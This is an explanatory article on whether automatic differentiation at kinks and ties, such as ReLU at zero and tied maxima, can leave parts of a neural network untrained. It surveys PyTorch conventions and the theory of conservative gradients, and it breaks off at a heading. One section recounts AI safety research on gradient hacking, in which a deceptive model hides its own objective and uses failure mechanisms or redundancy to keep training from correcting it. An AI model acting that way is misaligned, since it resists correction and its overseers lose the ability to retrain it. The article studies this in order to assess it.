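# Can automatic differentiation at nonsmooth points shield parts of a neural network from training?

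## What it would mean for a component to escape training

Automatic differentiation (autodiff) computes the derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to each operation and combining the results. Nearly all neural network training depends on it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training uses the derivatives to change the weights in small steps that should reduce the network's errors. Some of the most common operations in a network have no derivative at certain points, where the software instead returns a number that its programmers chose by convention. If that number is zero when it should not be, the weights that affect the output only through that operation do not change. Whether a working part of a network could escape training in this way depends partly on calculus and partly on which points networks reach during training in practice.

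### Loss, gradient and backward pass

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. For fixed data the loss L depends only on the weights, so each weight w has a partial derivative ∂L/∂w, the rate at which L changes when w alone changes. The list of all these partial derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight at once by the rule

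w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the same rule but computes the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step, since the whole data set would take too long. Under this rule, a weight whose partial derivative is zero does not move.

Large networks have billions of weights, so changing each one separately to see how the loss responds would be impractical. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient together. It runs the network forward and records the intermediate values, then works back from the loss towards the weights, multiplying by the derivative of each operation it passes.

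A network with two weights is enough to see this. It takes a number x, multiplies it by w₁, applies the function ReLU, and multiplies the result by w₂. ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, let the desired output be 5, and let the loss be the squared error. The forward run gives

- z = w₁x = 1
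- a = ReLU(z) = 1
- ŷ = w₂a = 3
- L = (ŷ − 5)² = 4

and the backward pass gives

- ∂L/∂ŷ = 2(3 − 5) = −4
- ∂L/∂w₂ = −4 × a = −4
- ∂L/∂a = −4 × w₂ = −12
- ∂L/∂z = −12 × ReLU′(1) = −12 × 1 = −12
- ∂L/∂w₁ = −12 × x = −24

With η = 0.01, the step takes w₁ to 0.74 and w₂ to 3.04. The output rises to about 4.50 and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.25.

The derivative for w₁ is a product of factors, one for each operation between that weight and the loss. A single zero among them wipes out the whole product, however large the others are. (Where several paths lead from a weight to the loss, autodiff adds up the products, and all of them must vanish or cancel.)

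### Kinks, ties and sets of measure zero

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at zero. A point where a function is continuous but has no derivative is called a kink. The operations max and min have kinks, called ties, wherever two of their inputs both equal the output. At a tie between x and y, raising x alone leaves min(x, y) unchanged, while lowering x alone lowers the minimum by the same amount. The backward pass must still multiply by some number at a kink, and for ReLU at zero that number is usually 0.

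The standard reason for not worrying about this is that randomly drawn weights almost never land on a kink. In the two-weight network, the kink lies at w₁ = 0, which is a line in the plane of w₁ and w₂. A line has no area (it has "measure zero"), so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the plane falls on it with probability zero. The same holds in a space of a billion weights, where the kinks of an ordinary ReLU network typically lie on surfaces without volume. This is a good argument for a random starting point, but it is less conclusive in practice. Once training begins, the weights are no longer independent random draws. Engineers also sometimes start particular weights at exactly zero, and a computer stores only finitely many different numbers.

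### Shielded components and two kinds of zero

Let a *shielded component* be a part of a network that affects the output during training but whose weights receive no update from the loss. The definition is limited to updates from the loss because many training recipes also include weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero regardless of the loss and would slowly erode a shielded component. The cases of interest are those in which changing the component would lower the loss, since a component that is already as good as it can be is expected to have a zero gradient.

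If w₁ is 0 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the output is 0, the loss is 25, and the backward pass gives w₁ a derivative of −60 × ReLU′(0), which is zero under the usual convention that ReLU′(0) = 0. But raising w₁ to 0.01 raises the output to 0.06 and lowers the loss to about 24.40, a fall of nearly 60 per unit of w₁. This is an *incorrect zero gradient*, meaning that autodiff returns zero although a small change in the weights would change the loss to first order (in proportion to the size of the change). Since 0 times any input is 0, the ReLU's input is at the kink for every training example, so training never changes w₁.

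This unit outputs only zeros, so it hardly counts as a working component. If it instead computes ReLU(w₁x) + 1, it sends the value 1 to the rest of the network and w₂ trains as usual, but w₁ still receives no update. The modified unit is a very small component that an error in automatic differentiation shields from training.

A *correct zero gradient* looks the same from outside. Suppose w₁ = −0.5 in the altered unit and all training inputs are positive. The input to ReLU is then always negative, where the function is flat, so small changes to w₁ don't affect the loss. The derivative really is zero, and autodiff computes it correctly. Raising w₁ above zero could reduce the loss, but the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current value of w₁.

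If ReLU′(0) were set to 1, the unit at w₁ = 0 in the worked example would receive a derivative of −24 and start to move. No choice of ReLU′(0) would help the unit at w₁ = −0.5, which is far from any kink. The measure-zero argument does not apply to that unit either, because for positive inputs the flat region takes up half the plane, and a random start can easily land there.

Both cases differ from that of a component that no longer affects the output. Gao (2021) pointed out in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* that multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero is a very easy way to keep gradients away from it, but that this makes the subnetwork useless because no information gets out. In the original two-weight network, this means setting w₂ = 0. With w₁ = 0.5, the derivative for w₁ is then correctly zero. But the derivative for w₂ is −10, so one step at the same learning rate raises w₂ to 0.1,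 and from then on w₁ trains again.

Nor does a small gradient mean that a component does nothing. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) compared the gradient size of components with their causal importance in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on small algorithmic tasks. The correlation was 0.73 when the task was to reverse a sequence and 0.32 when it was to sort one, and in some cases it was slightly negative. Removing low-gradient components could destroy the network's ability to generalize. These components were not shielded from training, since their gradients were low but not zero.

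### Where the question came from

Interest in shielding grew out of a worry in AI safety research about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) took up a footnote in an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about models that acquire their own objective during training and hide the fact. Hubinger suggested that such a deceptive mesa-optimizer might influence its own updates. The model has no access to the training software, but its behaviour determines the loss, and the loss determines the gradient. In the leading example, the model checks whether its objective is still intact and fails badly if not. Any change to the objective, with all other weights fixed, would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would leave the objective unchanged.

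A commenter objected that a sharp threshold for failure doesn't affect the gradient until a step has already crossed it, and that if the failure sets in gradually, the gradient will weaken the check itself. Another commenter replied that redundancy could protect the check. Suppose that two subnetworks can each make the model fail, and that they always act together. In a classifier of cats and dogs, one might falsely detect whiskers and the other cat's eyes, with either error being enough to make the model classify a dog as a cat. Changing any single weight in either subnetwork would not disable the mechanism, so the partial derivatives for all those weights should be close to zero. The commenter claimed only that such mechanisms could exist and that a sufficiently capable model might construct one, not that they would arise by chance.

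The objector answered that the logical operation OR is not differentiable, so a network would have to implement a continuous approximation to it, which would probably let a gradient through. In the objector's example, the two subnetworks output 1 while the model's objective is intact and 0 once it is corrupted, and the model multiplies the two outputs. When both are 0, neither subnetwork receives any gradient, because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. The objector conceded this but argued that the gradient could still change the part that does the multiplying, and that it would have acted on the subnetworks while their outputs were moving from 1 to 0. The zero gradient in this example is correct in the sense used above, because multiplication is differentiable everywhere.

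In the same discussion, one participant recalled an experiment they had run a year and a half earlier. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to mistake one digit for another (a 3 for an 8, or something similar) while keeping the gradients on both digits at zero. They hoped the mistake would survive further training on correct labels. It did not, though they had not tried very hard.

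The discussion under Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) raised redundancy again, this time with both subnetworks reading the same internal value so that they would always activate together. The reply was that gradient descent would then reduce the weights that compute that value. A shield therefore also has to protect the weights that compute the component's inputs.

Gao's post appeared two days later and summarized a long attempt, on the chat server of the research group EleutherAI, to build a gradient hacker by hand. In the design that Gao described, one subnetwork, h, does the task while a second, m, learns something else. Two functions, f and g, turn each training example x into a question and an answer for m, whose loss is L(m(f(x)), g(x)). An enforcement mechanism degrades the output of h according to that loss. Everything except h and m has to stay fixed. Otherwise, training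 would gradually change f and g until the second objective was trivially easy, and it would switch off the enforcement mechanism. Simply blocking gradients might work for f and g, but it would not work for L and the enforcement mechanism, because gradients must pass through them for m to learn.

Besides multiplication by zero, Gao listed three ways to protect a subnetwork. The subnetwork could use a hard-coded part of the architecture that has no trainable weights. It could contain an operation that passes values forward but zero gradients back, such as a staircase function or a trick with rounding errors. Or another part of the network could come to depend on it so closely that any small change to it would soon be reversed, though Gao thought this arrangement would be unstable. The group found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

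Kinks first come up at the end of this post and in the comments on it. Gao asked whether one could rule out gradient hacking for all functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable except at countably many points, a condition meant to admit ReLU and exclude staircases. The condition is too narrow, because even in the two-weight network the kinks fill a line, which has uncountably many points. It should instead require the kinks to have measure zero. A commenter proposed redundancy again, arguing that a weight's gradient is zero if changing that weight alone would not affect the loss. Someone replied by asking what the gradient of min(x, y) is. At a tie, changing x alone has no effect in one direction and a full effect in the other, so the commenter's argument doesn't determine the gradient, and the update depends on what the software returns. A further reply offered a short proof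 that redundancy cannot work, but the proof assumes that derivatives exist wherever the two copies agree, which is not true at a tie.

The question was still open in 2023. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reported failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand. *Challenge*, a post from March 2023, invited readers to construct a gradient hacker, or prove that none can exist, in a network that takes its own weights as input and trains in infinitely small steps.

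Most of this debate concerns models that scheme. Shielding by a kink requires no scheming, and one can examine it as a plain question about software and calculus. It requires three claims to be true together:

1. Autodiff returns wrong values at some kinks and ties.
2. A network can arrive at such a point during training and remain there, even though the points have measure zero.
3. The wrong values there are zeros, and they protect a component that affects the output and that the loss would otherwise change.

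The altered unit with w₁ = 0 satisfies nearly all of this, but w₁ was zero by assumption, and no training run brought the unit to the kink.

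## What autodiff returns at kinks and ties

The first of the three claims is that autodiff returns wrong values at some kinks and ties, which anyone can check in the software's source code. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used neural network libraries, contain a derivative formula for each of their basic operations. Sometimes a programmer chose the value at a kink deliberately, and sometimes it follows from an incidental detail, such as writing x > 0 where x ≥ 0 would have worked equally well.

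Mathematicians often use the *Clarke subdifferential* in place of the missing derivative at a kink. At any point, this set contains the values that the ordinary gradients at nearby points approach as those points close in, and everything between those values (in several dimensions, their convex hull). The slopes on either side of ReLU's kink are 0 and 1, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from 0 to 1. Where a function has a continuous derivative, the set contains only that derivative.

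Autodiff is wrong if it returns a value outside the set, but a value inside the set can still do harm. ReLU's interval includes 0, and returning 0 kept w₁ from changing in the altered unit.

### PyTorch's order of rules

According to PyTorch's *autograd.rst*, the documentation of the library's autodiff system in version 2.6, the computed gradient is only valid if every elementary operation in the program is differentiable. For the other cases, the developers apply the following rules in order:

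1. If the function has a derivative at the point, use it.
2. If the function is convex near the point (it bends upwards, as |x| does), use the subgradient of minimum norm.
3. If the function is concave near the point, use the supergradient of minimum norm, which amounts to applying rule 2 to −f.
4. If the function is at least defined at the point, extend the gradient there by continuity. The result may be infinite, as for the square root at 0. If several values are possible, pick one arbitrarily.
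5. If the function is not defined at the point, as with the logarithm of −1, the value is arbitrary. Most operations use NaN ("not a number").
6. If the operation is not a deterministic function of its inputs, mark it as non-differentiable, so that the backward pass raises an error.

A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For convex functions, the set of these slopes is the Clarke subdifferential. The minimum-norm subgradient is the shortest vector in this set or, in one dimension, the number closest to zero. Rule 2 therefore gives 0 for ReLU at zero, and also for |x| at zero, where the subgradients run from −1 to 1.

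The documentation justifies rule 2 by saying that the shortest subgradient gives the direction of steepest descent. This is a good reason when the convex function is itself the quantity to be minimized, because its shortest subgradient is then zero only at a minimum. But a framework applies the rule to each operation separately, and the loss may fall when an operation's output rises.

Suppose the altered unit computes |w₁x| + 1 instead of ReLU(w₁x) + 1, with x = 2, w₂ = 3 and a desired output of 5 as before. At w₁ = 0 the loss is 4. Moving w₁ by 0.01 in either direction lowers the loss to about 3.76, but the rule gives the absolute value a derivative of 0, so w₁ does not change. The loss has a local maximum at w₁ = 0, and the rule returns the same zero there as it would at a local minimum.

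### What the code does

PyTorch's derivative formulas are in *derivatives.yaml*, a source file with an entry for each operation. The table below compares the values they give with the Clarke subdifferential. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a dimension is one of its axes. Clamp replaces any number outside a given range with the nearest bound. The operation fmax differs from maximum in how it treats NaN.

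| Operation | Point | Clarke subdifferential | PyTorch returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | x = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Absolute value | x = 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Square root | x = 0 | none, as the slope grows without limit | infinity |
| Euclidean norm (length of a vector) | zero vector | all vectors of length 1 or less | zero vector, according to rule 2 |
| Clamp with fixed bounds | x equal to a bound | 0 to 1 | 1 |
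| maximum(a, b) | a = b | (1, 0), (0, 1) and all points between | (1/2, 1/2) |
| fmax(a, b) | a = b | the same | (1, 0) |
| max of a whole tensor, or amax | k tied elements | k non-negative numbers that add up to 1 | 1/k for each |
| max over one dimension | k tied elements | the same | 1 for the selected element, 0 for the rest |

PyTorch's official documentation for *torch.max* (version 2.9) and *torch.amax* (version 2.13) also gives the results in the last two rows. (PyTorch has since reached version 2.14.) TensorFlow returns the same derivative as PyTorch for ReLU at zero. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) found that TensorFlow returns 0 there, both for its own ReLU and for a hand-written version, "if x ≤ 0, return 0; otherwise return x".

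The entry for clamp departs from the documented order. Clamp is convex at its lower bound and concave at its upper bound, so rules 2 and 3 would both give 0. According to a comment in PyTorch's source file, the developers return 1 because getting a gradient at the bounds is "empirically" helpful. The software does not force formulas to follow the rules. In the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a user searched the source code for the word "convex", found no test for convexity, and concluded that the rules are guidance for developers, who write each formula by hand.

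PyTorch offers at least three ways to compute ReLU that have the same output for every x but different derivatives at zero. The derivative at zero is 0 for relu(x), 1/2 for maximum(x, 0), and 1 for clamp with a lower bound of 0. In the altered unit at w₁ = 0, they would give w₁ a derivative of 0, −12 and −24 respectively. So the weight stays at 0 with relu, but starts to move at the first step with either alternative.

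The infinite slope of the square root at 0 causes a different kind of failure. If |x| is written as the square root of x², the backward pass at x = 0 multiplies infinity by the derivative of x², which is 0, and the result is NaN. An update with NaN turns the weight itself into NaN, which destroys the weight instead of preserving it.

### Autodiff differentiates programs

The three versions of ReLU in PyTorch differ because their authors chose different conventions. The same disagreement can arise with a single convention. Bolte and Pauwels demonstrated this in TensorFlow with three programs that use only the built-in relu:

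- relu(t)
- relu₂(t) = relu(−t) + t
- relu₃(t) = ½(relu(t) + relu₂(t))

For positive t, relu(−t) is 0, so relu₂(t) = relu(−t) + t returns t. For negative t, relu(−t) is −t, so the sum is 0. So relu₂ is the same function as relu, and so is their average, relu₃. But at zero, where autodiff uses relu′(0) = 0, it gives relu₂ the derivative −relu′(0) + 1 = 1 and relu₃ the average of 0 and 1, which is 1/2.

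Autodiff cannot detect that the programs are equivalent, because it only has access to the operations that were executed. The PyTorch documentation describes this as "what you run is what you differentiate". If a program branches, autodiff differentiates only the branch taken. Changing x ≤ 0 to x < 0 in the hand-written ReLU doesn't change any output, but at zero the program now takes the branch that returns x, so the derivative there becomes 1.

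Subtracting one version of ReLU from another gives the function zero(t) = relu₂(t) − relu(t), which is 0 for every t, but autodiff returns 1 − 0 = 1 for its derivative at t = 0. The program x − zero(x) therefore always returns x, but autodiff returns 1 − 1 = 0 for its derivative at x = 0, where the true derivative is 1. Bolte and Pauwels call points with such incorrect zero gradients artificial critical points. The existence of such a point does not by itself show that training can stop there.

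A less contrived program than x − zero(x) for the same function is relu(x) − relu(−x), which a network can compute with two ReLU units. Autodiff takes the derivative of each relu to be 0 at x = 0, so it again returns 0. The computed derivative can also be too large. The program 10x − 9(relu(x) − relu(−x)) also returns x, but its computed derivative at zero is 10. The Clarke subdifferential of this function contains only 1, so both 0 and 10 are wrong, and the first of the three claims is true.

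### Why no theory of functions can predict the output

One might hope to find a more generous notion of derivative that covers all these answers. It would take a function, ignore the program that computes it, and assign to each point a set of acceptable derivatives. The Clarke subdifferential is an operator of this kind, but it is too narrow, as the last examples show. Bolte and Pauwels proved that no useful operator is wide enough. They imposed two conditions:

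- The set for a function at a point contains whatever autodiff returns there, for every program that computes the function.
- The set for ReLU at zero contains 0.

The only operator that meets both conditions is the trivial one, which accepts every number as a derivative of every function at every point.

The proof uses the function zero from above. For any function f of one variable, point s and number r, we can add r · zero(t − s) to a program for f without changing its output, because the added term is always 0. But the derivative that autodiff computes at s changes by r, because autodiff gives zero a derivative of 1 at its kink. The set of acceptable derivatives of f at s must therefore contain the new value too. Since r, s and f were arbitrary, this set contains every real number, at every point and for every such function. Bolte and Pauwels illustrated the construction with the sine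 function, whose computed derivative they could set to any value at chosen points.

A different convention for ReLU would not make all programs for the same function return the same derivative. If a framework sets relu′(0) = c, then relu(−t) + t, which equals relu(t), has the computed derivative 1 − c at zero. This matches c only if c = 1/2. But relu(relu(t)) also equals relu(t), and its computed derivative at zero is c², which matches c only if c is 0 or 1. No value of c meets both conditions.

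The theorem does not affect programs that combine smooth functions in a smooth way. For these, autodiff returns the true derivative however the programmer arranged the operations. Even in nonsmooth programs, the problem arises only at particular points. For example, relu, relu₂ and relu₃ disagree only at t = 0. But the theorem implies that one cannot tell from the loss function alone whether a component at a kink will receive an update. One has to look at the code, because two networks that produce the same outputs for every setting of their weights can get different gradients at the same point.

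Bolte and Pauwels cite an earlier attempt to repair autodiff, a 2018 algorithm that computes members of the Clarke subdifferential if the program satisfies certain "qualification" conditions. They considered such conditions extremely hard to check and almost impossible to enforce in practice. They instead left the software as it is and described what it does.

### Three programs for a maximum

Ties show the same dependence on the program, and here the choice decides which of two components gets the update. The larger of two numbers a and b can be written in at least three ways. With relu′(0) = 0 and a derivative of 0 for the absolute value at zero, the computed gradients at a = b are as follows:

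| Program for max(a, b) | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| b + relu(a − b) | relu′(0) = 0 | 1 − relu′(0) = 1 |
| a + relu(b − a) | 1 − relu′(0) = 1 | relu′(0) = 0 |
| (a + b + \|a − b\|)/2 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 | (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2 |

When a and b differ, all three programs give the larger input a derivative of 1 and the smaller one 0. At a tie, all three answers lie in the Clarke subdifferential. In each case the two derivatives add up to 1, as they should, because raising both inputs by the same small amount raises the maximum by that amount.

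PyTorch's maximum behaves like the third program. The explanation in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* is again the minimum norm, because the midpoint is the closest point to the origin on the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The operation fmax behaves like the second program in the backward pass. But autodiff also has a forward mode, which carries derivatives from the inputs to the output, and in that mode the entry for fmax in PyTorch's source file assigns the whole derivative to b at a tie, because the backward formula tests whether a ≥ b and the forward formula tests whether a > b. Training uses the backward pass, so this inconsistency hardly matters in practice.

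When elements tie for the maximum, the gradient can depend on whether the code uses PyTorch's max or Python's. *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* reports that for a tensor with two elements equal to 1, torch.max gives the gradient (0.5, 0.5), while Python's built-in max gives (1, 0). The built-in function returns the first of the largest elements, and autodiff differentiates that selection.

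In the PyTorch forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, Jake asked about a similar discrepancy. For the numbers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the minimum over the whole tensor gave the gradient (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the minimum over dimension 0 gave (1, 0, 0), although both operations return the same value. A developer replied that the second operation also returns the position of the minimum, so the gradient should go only to that position. Another user thought consistency mattered more and asked for a realistic case where anyone would want the minimum-norm gradient, (0.5, 0, 0.5). The developer blamed the naming, since two different operations are both called min, but said that renaming one would break existing code.

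Max pooling, an operation in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, also came up in the same thread. When all four values in a patch are equal, PyTorch sends the whole gradient to one of them. The developer agreed that this departs from the minimum-norm rule and is a bug, but saw little interest in fixing it, since the result is still a valid subgradient.

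### Rules that give the wrong total

A gradient rule for max(a, b) could shield both inputs from training if it passed nothing to either at a tie. A programmer could easily write such a rule by accident, by passing the gradient to a if a > b and to b if b > a. This is correct whenever the inputs differ, so a test on random inputs would probably not reveal the fault. At a tie, both conditions are false and the computed gradient is (0, 0), which lies outside the Clarke subdifferential. Two tied copies of a component would then receive no update.

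None of the entries for max and min in PyTorch's source file has this fault. The formula for maximum uses two strict comparisons to decide which input gets no gradient. Input a gets zero if a < b, b gets zero if a > b, and each gets half at a tie. The formula for fmax uses a single comparison for one input and its negation for the other, so one of the two always receives the gradient. In a clamp from below with an adjustable bound, the input likewise gets the gradient if it is at least the bound, and the bound gets it if the input is smaller.

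The errors that developers have found or documented at ties give too much gradient. According to the developer in Jake's thread, PyTorch's minimum over a whole tensor once gave every tied element a derivative of 1. With two tied elements, the derivatives added up to 2 and so did not form a subgradient, and the developers corrected the rule to the even split. In PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework, max still works like this. According to the documentation for *amax*, amax divides the gradient evenly among equal maximum values, while max passes the full gradient to each.

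PyTorch's median over a dimension can also return too large a gradient. If several elements equal the median and the middle position falls among them, a small change to any one of them leaves the median where it is, so the correct derivative is zero for each. But PyTorch assigns the full gradient to the selected element, and a comment in the source file describes this as "in theory incorrect". In all of these cases, a tied component receives an update that is too large or that it should not have received, which is the opposite of being shielded.

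## Conservative gradients and what they guarantee

ReLU networks train well even though autodiff returns wrong derivatives at some kinks. To explain this, a theory must assign each point a set of acceptable derivatives that is large enough to contain whatever autodiff returns but small enough to imply something about training. The Clarke subdifferential is too small to always contain autodiff's output, and so is any useful set that depends only on the function. The conservative gradient solves this problem by also depending on the program that computes the function.

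### How autodiff leaves the Clarke subdifferential

The Clarke subdifferential is defined for functions that are locally Lipschitz, which means that near any given point their slopes stay below some finite bound. By a theorem of Rademacher, such a function has a gradient at almost every point, so every kink has points with gradients arbitrarily close to it. The Clarke subdifferential of f at x is

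∂ᶜf(x) = conv { lim ∇f(xₖ) : xₖ → x, and f has a gradient at every xₖ }

where conv stands for the convex hull. For |x| at zero, the only possible limits are −1 and 1, so the set is the interval from −1 to 1. For −|x| at zero the two slopes change places and the interval is the same. Both intervals contain 0, as the Clarke subdifferential must at any local minimum or maximum.

For smooth functions, the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and autodiff relies on this rule whenever it adds up contributions. For the Clarke subdifferential, only an inclusion holds:

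∂ᶜ(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂ᶜf(x) + ∂ᶜg(x)

Let f be |x| and g be −|x|. Their sum is 0 everywhere, so the left side at zero contains only 0. The right side contains every sum of one number from each interval, which gives everything from −2 to 2. The extra values come from adding slopes that the two functions never have at the same point. For example, the right side includes 1 + 1, but wherever |x| has slope 1, −|x| has slope −1.

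Autodiff can produce such a mismatch because it picks one element for each operation separately. *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, explains the wrong derivative of zero(t) = relu₂(t) − relu(t) this way. At the kink, autodiff uses slopes of 1 and 0 for the two programs. Each slope is acceptable alone, but the two never occur together at any nearby t. Similarly, for relu(x) − relu(−x), autodiff treats both units as inactive at zero, although no nearby x makes both inactive.

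The two sides of the sum rule are equal for convex functions, so a mismatch requires at least one nonconvex function. In a network, one negative weight after a ReLU is enough to produce such a function.

### A chain rule along curves

For a smooth function f of one variable, integrating f′ from x to y gives f(y) − f(x), and changing f′ at a single point doesn't change the integral. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) built on this in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, requiring only that a generalized derivative, integrated along any path, give the correct change in the function.

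Let D assign to each point x a nonempty set D(x) of vectors. The sets must stay bounded near every point, and if elements of D at points approaching x converge, their limit must belong to D(x). Then D is a *conservative gradient* of f (Bolte and Pauwels call it a conservative field) if every absolutely continuous curve γ satisfies

d/dt f(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)), at almost every time t.

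Here γ′(t) is the curve's velocity, and the dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. An absolutely continuous curve has a velocity at almost every time (the exceptions have total length zero), and its displacement is the integral of that velocity. It can stop, turn sharply or double back, but it cannot jump.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, which requires the integral of v · γ′ around any closed curve γ to be zero, whichever element v one picks at each point. Similarly, a conservative force in physics does no net work around a loop.

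Every element of D(x) has to give the true rate of change along a curve at almost every time, including elements that look wrong as derivatives. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, gives the example of a program for |x| that returns −x for negative x, x for positive x and 2x when x is exactly 0. The output is right everywhere, but automatic differentiation gives 2 at zero, which lies outside the Clarke subdifferential. Yet the set {−1, 1, 2} at zero, with the ordinary slopes elsewhere, is a conservative gradient. A curve that crosses zero at nonzero speed is there only for an instant, and such instants have total length zero, so they don't affect the condition. A curve that rests at zero has velocity 0, so 2 times the velocity is 0, the true rate of change of |x|.

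Traoré turned this observation into a short proof for any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces. The proof uses Stampacchia's lemma that an absolutely continuous function of time has derivative zero at almost every moment when its value is zero. Suppose two pieces, f₁ and f₂, meet at a kink. They have equal values there, so the difference f₁(γ(t)) − f₂(γ(t)) is zero for as long as the curve γ stays on the kink. By the lemma, the derivative of this difference is also zero at almost all of those times. The two gradients, even if they differ, therefore give the same rate of change along the curve: ∇f₁ · γ′ = ∇f₂ · γ′.

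### Backpropagation returns an element

Conservative gradients obey the sum rule that fails for the Clarke subdifferential. If every element of D₁ gives the true rate for f₁ at almost every time, and every element of D₂ does so for f₂, then the sum of any element of D₁ and any element of D₂ gives the true rate for f₁ + f₂ at almost every time, because the exceptional times for the two functions together still have total length zero. So the constant function |x| − |x| has a conservative gradient that is the interval [−2, 2] at zero and {0} elsewhere. The same reasoning works for compositions, with the derivatives of the inner and outer functions multiplied instead of added.

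Because a program is a finite sequence of such combinations, Bolte and Pauwels could prove a result about whole programs. If the derivative rule for every operation takes its values from a conservative gradient of that operation, then the vectors that autodiff can return for the program, in either forward or reverse mode, form a conservative gradient of the function it computes. This set of vectors depends on the program, not only on the function it computes, so the result does not conflict with their impossibility theorem about operators on functions. The result requires every operation to be locally Lipschitz, which excludes the square root at 0.

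They derived three further properties of any conservative gradient D of a function f:

- D(x) = {∇f(x)} for almost every x.
- The convex hull of D(x) contains the Clarke subdifferential at every x.
- For any two points v and w, and any choice g of elements of D, f(w) − f(v) = ∫₀¹ g((1 − t)v + tw) · (w − v) dt.

The proof that D equals the gradient of f almost everywhere starts with a straight line. The chain rule expresses the change in f along the line as an integral, so the elements of D give the correct slope along the line at almost every point on it. Applying this to all lines parallel to a coordinate axis gives the partial derivative in that direction almost everywhere in the space, and doing so for every axis gives the whole gradient.

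The convex hull of D(x) contains the Clarke subdifferential, so it contains zero at every local minimum. But it can also contain zero at points that are not critical in Clarke's sense. The integral formula guarantees that adding up autodiff's gradients along a straight line between two settings of the weights gives the true difference in loss, however many kinks the line crosses or runs along.

### Why "differentiable almost everywhere" is not enough

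The ordinary chain rule is not enough to prove that automatic differentiation is correct at almost every setting of the weights. Each operation has an ordinary derivative at almost every input, but Bolte and Pauwels pointed out that the outputs of one operation may all be points where the next has a kink.

The program max(t, t) is a minimal example. It passes t to max twice, so the inputs to max are tied for every t. Tied inputs form a line with no area in the plane of possible inputs, but the program never leaves that line. PyTorch's maximum gives each input a derivative of 1/2, for a total of 1, which is correct because max(t, t) = t. A rule that returned (0, 0) at ties would give a total of 0. PaddlePaddle's max passes the full gradient to every tied element, for a total of 2. All three rules are correct at almost every pair of inputs, but the last two give the wrong derivative of max(t,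 t) at every t.

ReLU networks reach kinks in a similar way. Bolte and Pauwels built networks of L layers with p units each and no bias terms, drew the weights at random between −1 and 1, and counted how often the forward pass computed ReLU(0). For some sizes this happened with substantial probability, because all p units of a layer receive negative inputs, and so output exactly zero, with probability 2⁻ᵖ. The next layer then receives only zeros, and every ReLU in it is at its kink. The probability that this happens somewhere in the network is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵖ)ᴸ⁻¹, or about 92 per cent for ten layers of width 2 and 0.9 per cent for ten layers of width 10.

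In these networks, the kinks don't cause autodiff to return a wrong gradient. The dead layer also outputs zero for all nearby weights, so the true gradient is zero, and autodiff returns zero whatever value it uses for ReLU′(0). The theorem about conservative gradients guarantees that autodiff matches the true gradient at almost every setting of the weights, in any program whose operations all follow suitable rules.

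### Errors point across a kink

Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, described exactly how far a conservative gradient can depart from the Clarke subdifferential. Their theorem concerns semialgebraic functions, whose graphs one can describe with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU networks with squared error are of this kind. For such a function one can divide the space into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly: open regions, the surfaces between them, the curves where surfaces meet, and isolated points. (The technical name is a Whitney stratification.) Every semialgebraic conservative gradient then satisfies

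D(x) ⊆ ∂ᶜf(x) + N(x)

where N(x) contains the vectors perpendicular to the piece on which x lies. Conversely, any semialgebraic choice of nonempty sets within this sum is a conservative gradient, provided that it meets the conditions on boundedness and limits.

Inside an open region, only the zero vector is perpendicular to the piece, so the error is zero. On a surface, any error is perpendicular to the surface, so the gradient's component along the surface is correct. At an isolated point, every direction counts as perpendicular, so the error can be any vector.

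ReLU has its kink at a single point, so the derivative programmed there can be any finite number, even −7, and the same theorems still hold. The kink of max(a, b) is the whole line a = b, where the inputs tie, and the slope along this line has to be correct. The derivatives with respect to a and b must therefore add up to 1 there, except perhaps at isolated points of the line. The pairs (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (3, −2) meet this condition, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. The condition therefore limits how far ties can protect copies of a component.

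In the altered unit ReLU(w₁x) + 1, the kink is the line w₁ = 0 in the plane of w₁ and w₂. Autodiff gives the correct derivative for w₂, which moves the network along this line, but the wrong one for w₁, which would move it off the line. An error in that direction can shield w₁ from training. The chain rule along curves does not rule this out, because while w₁ stays at zero its velocity is zero, so an error in its derivative contributes nothing to the computed rate of change.

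The theorem is more restrictive for large components. Suppose that autodiff wrongly returns zero for all 1,000 weights of a component, and that the network lies on a kink surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space. At least 999 independent ways of changing those weights run along the surface. The loss really is flat in these directions, so the error suppresses a slope in only one direction. To suppress slopes in more directions, the network must lie on a piece with fewer dimensions, such as the one where all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit are exactly zero.

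### Convergence of SGD

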